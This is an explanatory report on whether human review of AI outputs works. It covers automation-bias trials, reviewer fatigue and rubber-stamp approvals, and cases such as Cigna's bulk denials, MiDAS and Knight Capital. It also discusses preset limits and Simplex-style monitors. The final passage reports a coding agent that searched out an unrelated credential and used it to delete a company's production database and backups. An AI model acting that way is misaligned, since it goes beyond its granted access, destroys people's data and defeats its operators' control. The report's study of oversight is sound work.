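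When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero. Berger and colleagues argue that feedback lets people learn when to believe the AI. None of the original experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the better results could have another cause.

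An invoice company could try this cheaply by telling reviewers which of their approvals later proved wrong. It would learn about a duplicate payment when the supplier's next statement arrived, but it might not discover a convincing fraud for months, if ever. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### Deciding first

A reviewer who has to record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation cannot simply adopt it. The physicians in the dermatology experiment recorded their decisions first. When they had been right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases and abandoned it in the other 17. Nobody in that experiment saw the assistant's answer first, so the results cannot show how much the order helped.

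Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Physicians did better in both orders than with conventional resources, so the benefit does not depend on the physician deciding first. But physicians could perform well on average in both orders and still be worse at rejecting wrong advice in one of them.

The reviewer still has to do the whole job before the model's answer can save any time. A proper invoice check that takes ten minutes without the model takes ten minutes with it, plus any time needed to resolve a disagreement. But the company gets a record of the reviewers' initial decisions, which shows which errors they would have recognised without help.

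### Confidence displays and traffic lights

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence scores. This is unsurprising if those scores are as uninformative as the stated confidence that Alves and Vermeersch tested.

A warning from outside the model has done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had AI training. They each diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, marked with a traffic-light colour. The researchers averaged ratings from three models of different families.

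The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that a change to the screen can help professionals who receive wrong advice from a language model. The score combines all six cases, so it does not measure how often physicians caught wrong advice, and the gain is net of any losses from rejecting correct advice because of the warnings. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

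The light shows a person the verdict of a panel of models, so it can be wrong when the models share a mistake. Here the researchers had written the errors, and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. If ChatGPT made an error on its own, all three might agree with it and show the physician a green light, which could be worse than no light. An invoice company would do better to base the colour on the supplier's record, for example by showing red whenever the bank account has changed in the past month.

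### Training and planted errors

The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models, and wrong advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. A course of that length is therefore not enough to prevent such errors, but we can't tell whether it reduced them because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Professional experience seems to protect reviewers from AI errors more than courses on AI do. In Dratsch's study, the very experienced radiologists correctly rated more than twice as many of the misleading cases as the inexperienced ones did. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that, among 20 radiology residents, those with more training were markedly better protected, although the researchers want larger studies to confirm this. Experienced reviewers cost more, so the invoice company may have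 to choose between two of them and five beginners.

Organisations can also mix known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work. This raises the share of wrong cases, which should counter the prevalence effect, and allows immediate feedback. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to reduce misses when targets were rare. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Volunteers continued to miss fewer targets even after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

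The volunteers improved because they had become more willing to report a target, not because they had become better at telling one from a harmless object. That willingness also produces more false alarms. In the invoice company, the same change would probably lead reviewers to hold more honest payments along with the wrong ones.

Planted errors can also measure the catch rate, whether or not they improve reviewers' attention. If the true rate is about 60%, the company needs roughly 90 planted errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points. At two a day, that takes about nine weeks and uses about 2% of the reviewers' capacity. The errors have to resemble real ones, or the company will only learn how well its staff spot obvious fakes. The payment software also has to block planted invoices, since the reviewers will approve some.

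### From the experiment to the workplace

Participants in an experiment know that their mistakes will not harm patients or lose money. A physician who could face a complaint or a lawsuit may check more carefully, so accountability could make real catch rates higher than experimental ones. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Fear of blame could also make reviewers follow the model, if that is easier to defend afterwards.

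Written test cases also leave out much of what a professional would use. A doctor in a clinic can ask the patient another question, and a clerk can telephone the supplier. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed texts or structured tasks. Berger and colleagues cite a stronger criticism by Hullman and colleagues, who argue that some experiments give participants too little information to identify the right answer, so even a perfectly rational person would fail.

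At work, too, a reviewer may appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence needed for a judgement, as Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. An organisation that measures a low catch rate should check whether its approval screen shows that evidence before it blames its staff.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which some physicians had help from a chatbot before seeing a patient. Software did little better than chance at telling those physicians' notes from the notes of colleagues without the chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests ordered or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the physicians did not simply copy the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about how often physicians catch wrong outputs, because the researchers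 did not plant any errors, and the notes could look alike if the chatbot was usually right or if the physicians ignored it.

The Swedish breast-screening trial also involved accountable professionals and real patients, and radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it. The trial did not measure how often radiologists rejected a wrong score, which would have required tracking the cases the software got wrong.

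Experiments are also short. The typical participant in the studies Berger and colleagues examined saw about 30 cases in one session, whereas an invoice reviewer may see 48 a day for years, nearly all of them correct.

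## What happens to human review at high volume

Suppose a pipeline produces 4,000 outputs a day and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing every output would take 200 hours a day, the work of 25 people on eight-hour days. Five reviewers would have 36 seconds for each output.

The five reviewers could instead review 800 outputs properly and let the rest wait, but 16,000 would be waiting by the end of the first working week. An organisation in this position has to hire more reviewers, shorten each review, release some outputs without review or give part of the work to software. If managers do not choose, the reviewers have to, and their easiest option is to shorten each review.

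### A software company that doubled its output

Software companies reached this point early because AI tools write code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set engineers a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program.

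The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median length of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61.

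| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, but much of the increase was approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the shares and the volumes have the same starting point, about nine times as many pull requests went without human review by the end as at the start.

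A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read good code carefully and had nothing to add. Reviewers also did not rush every AI-written change. Compared with similar changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Human review fell partly because the company deliberately began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

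The available measures of quality stayed stable. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also don't show whether the unreviewed changes were the low-risk ones, as selective review would require. The company measured its success in merged pull requests, which did not reflect the change in reviewing. He et al. advise companies to also set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

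This company had an unlimited AI budget and many new projects, so its volume may have grown unusually fast. Public projects show a similar tendency, but the average effect is smaller. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations and measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a pull request. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

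Adding an AI reviewer has not clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combined a survey with interviews of 24 developers who had heavy review loads. Developers believed that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. The busiest teams may be the most likely to adopt it, which would hide a benefit. Reviewers in another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), complained of more pull requests and of low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. The software company StrongDM instead tells its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

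### How approvals change with experience

Users of Claude Code also manually approve less of the agent's work as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes data that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of work steps.

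Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This may be a sensible way to supervise code that a programmer can later undo, but it would not suit payments, which go out before anyone can interrupt. Automatic approval may also have risen because Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and some users took time to find the setting that turned this off. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

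Human review can also get worse within a single session. In the experiment where Anthropic hid a dangerous command among ordinary requests, paid testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Habit or fatigue could explain the decline, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Tired users can turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Reviewers in a payment pipeline should not be able to turn off the approval step, so the invoice company should reserve that power for someone who does not have to clear the queue.

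### Why a high approval rate proves little

In Anthropic's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests. The experiment with planted commands suggests that many of them approve by reflex. The approval rate alone does not suggest this, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were safe.

Suppose 40 of the 4,000 daily outputs are wrong. The table compares four reviewers, and assumes that the second never stops a correct output.

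| Reviewer | Share approved | Wrong outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.0% | 40 |
| Catches 60% of errors | 99.4% | 24 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects one output in 20 at random | 95.0% | about 2 |

The reviewer with the lowest approval rate looks the most demanding but can be nearly useless. A manager needs an independent estimate of how many outputs are wrong to interpret an approval rate.

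In Anthropic's data, the users who approve 97% of single requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users may reject a plan out of preference rather than because it contains an error, but the difference suggests that people pay attention when a question merits it. A pipeline might therefore have a person review one plan instead of fifty separate steps, provided that software then keeps the agent within the approved plan.

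### Bulk denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of the American health insurer Cigna. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for each diagnosis. Former employees told the reporters that doctors signed off on denials of the mismatched claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. One doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

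Cigna's internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes each, the same denials would have taken 15,000 hours, which is about 47 doctors' full-time work for those two months. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases each had handled.

The system also led Cigna to refuse more claims, because cheaper review made it profitable to deny small ones. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Company officials estimated that this would save $2.4 million a year by denying 17,800 claims that Cigna had previously paid, and they expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

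Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. A doctor who did not work for Cigna then read his medical record, saw that the test had confirmed a deficiency, and judged the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Human review worked on this third attempt, seven months after the test.

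Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that because reviews took place after treatment, nobody was denied care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in the resulting lawsuit, Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It disputes the 1.2-second figure and argues that written policies let a doctor decide quickly. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

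No court has decided who is right. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits in March 2025 but let part of the suit continue. The surviving claims allege breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. The parties were still questioning witnesses on 24 August, when they filed *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to ask for more time. Under their proposed schedule, the judge would consider whether the patients can sue as a group in 2027 at the earliest.

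Cigna's defence raises a fair question about how much a reviewer needs to do. If a policy covers a test only for five listed diagnoses, a doctor can confirm in seconds that the claim form lists none of them. But software can make the same comparison, so the doctor adds protection only by considering something the list leaves out, such as why van Terheyden's own physician ordered the test.

### MiDAS and Robodebt

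Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud in unemployment claims. MiDAS decided some cases by itself and sent others to an investigator, which allows a direct comparison of automated decisions with and without staff involvement. The state later re-examined every fraud penalty that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

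| Original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with an investigator had about half the reversal rate of cases without one. This is some evidence that people helped, but the state did not assign cases at random, and investigators may have received the clearer ones. The state still reversed almost 10,000 fraud findings in cases that had an investigator.

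Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight. Averaging gives her a wage of $500 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming. An investigator who accepted this method could check her file carefully and still find fraud. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

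More contact with claimants might have helped in other cases. In 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. The agency's earlier announcement, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), describes contact with the claimant as part of the original staff involvement, so this contact either failed or missed the relevant facts.

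Accounts of MiDAS often cite a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from the first batch of re-examined cases. The state cleared 20,965 of those 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The final figure of 85% covers many more automated cases. In most reversals, the claimant had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, so a reversal does not mean that the state owed the person money. The distinction still mattered to people facing fraud penalties. Ford School STPP (2024), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports a $20 million settlement after a wait of nearly nine years.

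Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar averaging error, with fewer people in a position to notice it. The scheme spread the annual income people had reported to the tax office evenly over the year, then compared it with what they had declared to the benefits agency each fortnight. Staff had previously investigated mismatches before the agency claimed a debt. The government removed most of this checking and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Restoring the old checks would have caught many false debts, because an employer's records show when someone worked. In Michigan, however, investigators based many of their decisions on averages, so adding a human reviewer without better evidence would have repeated the mistake.

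### Green's criticism of oversight rules

If a decision method is wrong, even a diligent reviewer may approve its errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and makes a broader version of this argument. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems seem acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable tool by saying a person makes the final decision. If the tool then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer.

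The Cigna case shows how blame can shift. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried the signature of a doctor who, according to the company's records, denied about 60,000 claims in one month. The doctor had not set up the list or decided how many doctors Cigna would employ. Jarmak recommends that organisations assign responsibility only where a person has control.

Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give evidence that any proposed human review works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. Michigan, for example, would have had to show that averaged wages identify fraud and that investigators catch the errors. A trial on a few hundred old cases might have exposed the problem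 before the state accused anyone.

One reply is that imperfect reviewers can still do some good. If even part of the difference between Michigan's two reversal rates came from the investigators' work, removing them would have produced more false accusations. Institutional approval also concerns a system in general, so no committee could have known about van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency, and somebody had to read his record. Public approval can also become a formality if officials have 50 systems to approve and only the suppliers' reports to rely on.

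These replies are persuasive against abolishing individual review, but Green does not propose that. His claim that an organisation should have to prove its review works is harder to answer. The laws on human decisions mostly specify the reviewer's qualifications and powers, and Cigna's reviewers were licensed doctors who could approve or refuse claims. A required test of what share of errors they caught would have been more informative than their credentials. Green's proposal covers governments, but an insurance regulator could ask a company for the same evidence.

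### Customs and agriculture officials disagree

American federal agencies are debating how involved people should be in the work of AI agents. MeriTalk (2026) reports a discussion on 21 October between officials from Customs and Border Protection and the Department of Agriculture. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the customs agency, said that "[the] human has always to be in the loop". Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the agriculture department, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, because of cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

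Phogat and Rojas may disagree less than they seem to, since "in the loop" can mean approving every action or supervising the work as a whole. If Phogat means approving every action, the number of reviewers must grow with the volume, and 4,000 three-minute decisions a day still require 25 people. Rojas's approach needs far fewer, but the agent reports only after it has acted, which is tolerable if its privileges allow only actions that staff can reverse. An agency that accepts his point about resources would still have to list the actions that staff can't reverse and find enough people to review them properly.

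### Signs of a review in name only

An organisation can find out whether its own review works by combining several measures. Each can mislead if used alone.

| Measure | Warning sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Reviewers decide faster than anyone could read the evidence | The case needs only a simple comparison |
| Overrides | Reviewers reject far fewer outputs than audits find wrong | The auditors had evidence that arrived later |
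| Planted errors | Reviewers miss most of them, or miss more as a shift goes on | The planted errors are harder than real ones |
| Reversals on appeal | Many appeals succeed | People with strong cases appeal, often with new evidence |

Review time is the easiest measure to collect, but an average can hide rushed approvals. One ten-minute review and 19 two-second approvals average about 32 seconds. The organisation should look at the whole distribution and record whether the reviewer opened the evidence. Long times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, especially after learning that managers track review times.

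Override rates become informative when compared with the error rate found by a random audit. If an audit finds that 2% of the model's outputs are wrong and reviewers reject 0.1% of all outputs, they catch at most one error in 20, even if every rejection is correct. The auditors need more time and better evidence than the reviewers had, or they will miss the same errors.

Planted errors give a steadier estimate of the catch rate than real ones, which are rare. In Jarmak's example, 1,000 outputs contain 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would include about two, so missing one would lower the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. The organisation should place some of the planted errors late in the day, because Anthropic's testers quickly stopped refusing dangerous commands.

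Appeals are the least reliable of the four because so few people make them. ProPublica reports that, according to letters from a congressional committee, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval for treatment, a different process from PXDX, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. At least 16% of the refusals were therefore overturned, but the success rate is little guide to how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. In Michigan, only about 7% of the state's fraud cases went through appeals, and when the state re-examined the rest, it reversed about 70% of them. An organisation should therefore re-examine a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed.

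The invoice company should also test whether a reviewer's rejection has any effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from a gate, which can stop the action. The company can have a reviewer reject a test payment and confirm that the payment software does not send it.

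## Where there is no time for a person to decide

Some outputs take effect before anyone could read them, however many reviewers an organisation employs. If a machine is about to overheat or an attacker is copying a database, the harm may be complete before a reviewer opens the approval screen. The organisation must either replace the reviewer with automatic limits that people set in advance or keep the model out of the task.

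Supporters of preset limits compare them to a fuse, which cuts the current without human approval because an engineer worked out beforehand how much the wire could carry. Critics reply that an engineer can know the limits of a wire, but nobody can list everything an AI agent might do. They would not give a model a job that no person can supervise in time.

The dispute covers fewer cases than it seems to, because actions that software can take quickly are not always urgent. Software can send the $48,000 payment instantly, but the supplier can usually wait until the afternoon, so the company can hold the payment for a reviewer. Limits have to replace the reviewer only when waiting does harm, as it can in trading, industrial control and cyber defence.

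### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its customers' orders to the stock market. The software acted far faster than the people supervising it, though it was not an AI system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

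The software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out as shares became available. An old feature called Power Peg had done this too, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

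When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. From 212 customer orders, the faulty code produced four million trades in 45 minutes, almost 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

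Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Senior employees saw an unusual position building at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

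Knight also had a limit that could have prevented most of the loss. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second, and even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. By then, at the average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

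### Limits before an order leaves

The SEC already had a rule against this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to the market. Such a broker must have controls that are reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders with an erroneous price or size, judged one by one or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

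The broker must also describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

A limit works only if the check is in the right place. Knight had controls in several systems that handled orders before they reached the faulty software, but not enough after it. The SEC faulted the firm for lacking adequate controls immediately before orders left for the market, such as one comparing outgoing orders with those that had come in. That comparison requires no judgement about whether a trade is wise, and it would have shown 212 orders going in and millions coming out. A check on each order alone could have missed the problem, because one small order can look ordinary.

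Under this rule, people choose the limits and decide when to disconnect a system, but they do not have to approve each order. Their role can still become a formality. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. Eight senior employees had certified a report to him with a similar mistake. The reviews behind these certificates did not consider what would happen if the order software malfunctioned.

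Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule. Parts of the rule had already applied for a year when the failure happened, so the legal duty to have limits had not ensured that anyone connected them.

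### AI in industrial control

A broker can usually stop sending orders without endangering anyone, but in a power station or water plant, stopping can be as dangerous as carrying on. Operational technology (computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment) therefore needs a limit on the model and a safe way to continue once the model reaches it.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, advises owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A model may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing. The agencies think large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

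Many uses of AI in a plant do not need an instant response. In one of the agencies' examples, a model predicts a generator's failure 30 days ahead, which gives an engineer time to inspect it. In another, the model can read the plant's data but cannot send commands, and a separate statistical check flags unusual predictions. A wrong prediction could still lead the company to replace a part too early, but a person has time to question it.

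For models that do influence equipment, the guidance recommends several safeguards:

- Engineers set safe operating bounds for the equipment, which also help them notice when the model changes or becomes less accurate.
- Safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors create points at which a person can step in.
- If the model's outputs fall below a set standard, the plant returns to traditional automation or manual control.
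- Staff keep the skills to run the plant without AI, and learn to check its outputs against temperature, vibration, voltage or their own senses.

The alternative sensors matter because a limit is only as reliable as the reading it uses. If a faulty sensor reports 150 °C when a chemical reactor is at 195 °C, neither the model nor the limit will detect the danger. A second sensor helps only if the same fault or attacker cannot affect both sensors.

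A plant cannot return to manual control if nobody remembers how to run it by hand, and the agencies expect heavy reliance on AI to erode this knowledge. A company that names "manual operation" as its fallback should make staff practise it and check how long they take to take over. If they need ten minutes and the equipment allows only one, the fallback has to be automatic.

### The Simplex design

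The return to simpler control also has to happen early enough to work. Control engineers have a design for this called Simplex. A complex controller, which can be an AI model, normally runs the equipment. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it can keep the equipment safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the equipment safe.

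Consider a reactor that must stay below 200 °C and can heat up by at most 2 °C a second. The monitor reads the temperature every second, and the handover takes another second. Cooling then takes 15 seconds to stop the rise, during which the temperature climbs a further 15 °C. The monitor therefore has to hand over at:

200 − 2 × (1 + 1) − 15 = 181 °C

If the monitor instead alerted an operator who took 30 seconds to respond, the alert would have to come at 123 °C:

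200 − 2 × (1 + 30) − 15 = 123 °C

The reactor may be unable to function properly at that temperature. If so, waiting for a person to decide would make the plant useless, and raising the alert point would make it unsafe.

Simplex answers part of the critics' objection, because the engineers do not have to predict what the AI controller will do. However the controller fails, the reactor will stay below 200 °C if the temperature reading is right, the heating rate is no higher than the engineers assumed, the cooling works, and the controller cannot change the monitor or disable the cooling. The engineers do have to understand the reactor, which is usually easier than understanding the model.

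The design does not prevent mistakes inside the boundary. If the product needs 160 °C and the AI controller holds the reactor at 175 °C, it can ruin a day's output without triggering a handover. Simplex also requires a safe state that the simple controller can always reach, which cooling provides for this reactor. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its simple controller would have to keep flying it.

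### Zero trust in a plant

Zero trust also has to change when a failed check could hurt someone. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA, the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State, describes wholesale use of office-network methods in plants as neither reasonable nor feasible. Plant equipment may stay in service for decades. Some of it cannot check who sent a command, and an ordinary security scan can knock an old device offline.

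A payment pipeline should fail closed, but a plant can't apply that rule to every command. If an expired certificate blocks the command to open a pressure-relief valve, the security check could cause an accident. The guide generally recommends digital signatures over full encryption because equipment can still read an unencrypted message after a certificate expires. It also calls emergency access "non-negotiable". An operator might get this access through a "break-glass" account, which works for a limited time and which auditors examine closely afterwards.

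The guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot disable the other. This would also protect the cooling in the Simplex example from a faulty AI controller. The guide also describes a monitoring method that defines the range of valid behaviour, much as engineers do for simple safety systems. This method suits a plant better than an office because a plant's equipment does much the same thing every day.

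People also have to decide in advance when to disconnect equipment. An owner might shut the plant down if attackers get into the safety network, accepting a financial loss to avoid injuries, but keep it running if they get into an engineering workstation that is not connected to anything. CISA and the other departments want owners to write down these decisions, name the people who may carry them out, review the plan at least quarterly and test it at least once a year. Knight's engineers had to make such a decision without a plan while the orders were still going out.

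### The cost of waiting during a cyber attack

In cyber defence, the attacker can decide how much time the defender has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (July 2026) warns that attackers may use AI to work out within hours how to exploit a weakness, and to attack many organisations at once. It recommends automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". Blocking one suspicious account for an hour could meet all three conditions, but wiping a server would not.

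The Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises organisations to install software patches automatically on internet-facing services if the risk of a faulty patch is acceptably low or staff can easily undo it. It also wants boards to accept that this will sometimes make those services briefly unavailable.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) says that AI can run several response plans "at machine speed", but that a person should approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back its data. In uncertain cases, the AI should propose a response for a person to review. NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the Canadian, British and New Zealand agencies as co-authors of this guidance.

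A security team can estimate when software should act first. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, r the harm that a real attack does each minute, t the minutes an analyst needs to decide, and W the cost of isolating a system needlessly. Waiting costs prt on average, and acting at once costs (1 − p)W. The software should therefore act first when:

p > W / (rt + W)

If an attack does $5,000 of harm a minute and an analyst needs 20 minutes to decide, waiting during a real attack costs $100,000. The table shows how likely an attack must be before the software isolates a system by itself. The amounts are illustrative.

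| System | Cost of isolating it needlessly | Isolate at once if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| One web server | $2,000 | 2% |
| A whole production line | $400,000 | 80% |

This is why the scope of an automatic response matters. The calculation assumes that isolation stops the attack and that the analyst would have reached the right answer. It also leaves out physical danger, which could rule out automatically isolating the production line, however likely an attack is.

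A 2% threshold may be worthwhile for a single server and still cause trouble, because at that level the software isolates the server needlessly 49 times for each real attack. An attacker who learns what triggers the response could also set it off to keep a website offline. The company can limit the defence software too, for example by letting it isolate a server three times in an hour before an analyst has to take over.

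People are still needed after the software acts, however fast it is. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, defenders benefit from AI only if they adopt it at least as quickly as attackers and have the capacity to verify and act on what it finds. In the example, an analyst has to examine the isolated server and decide whether to reconnect it.

### Permitted actions that are still wrong

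All these limits apply to things software can measure, such as a temperature, a total or a permission. They cannot show whether an action makes sense for the task, so an agent can stay within every limit and still do something that none of the people responsible wanted.

In April 2026, a programming agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, sent one command to the company's hosting provider, Railway, which also erased the backups stored with the database. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane) gives the founder's account.

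According to a post on the blog aggregator bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, then searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential for managing web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

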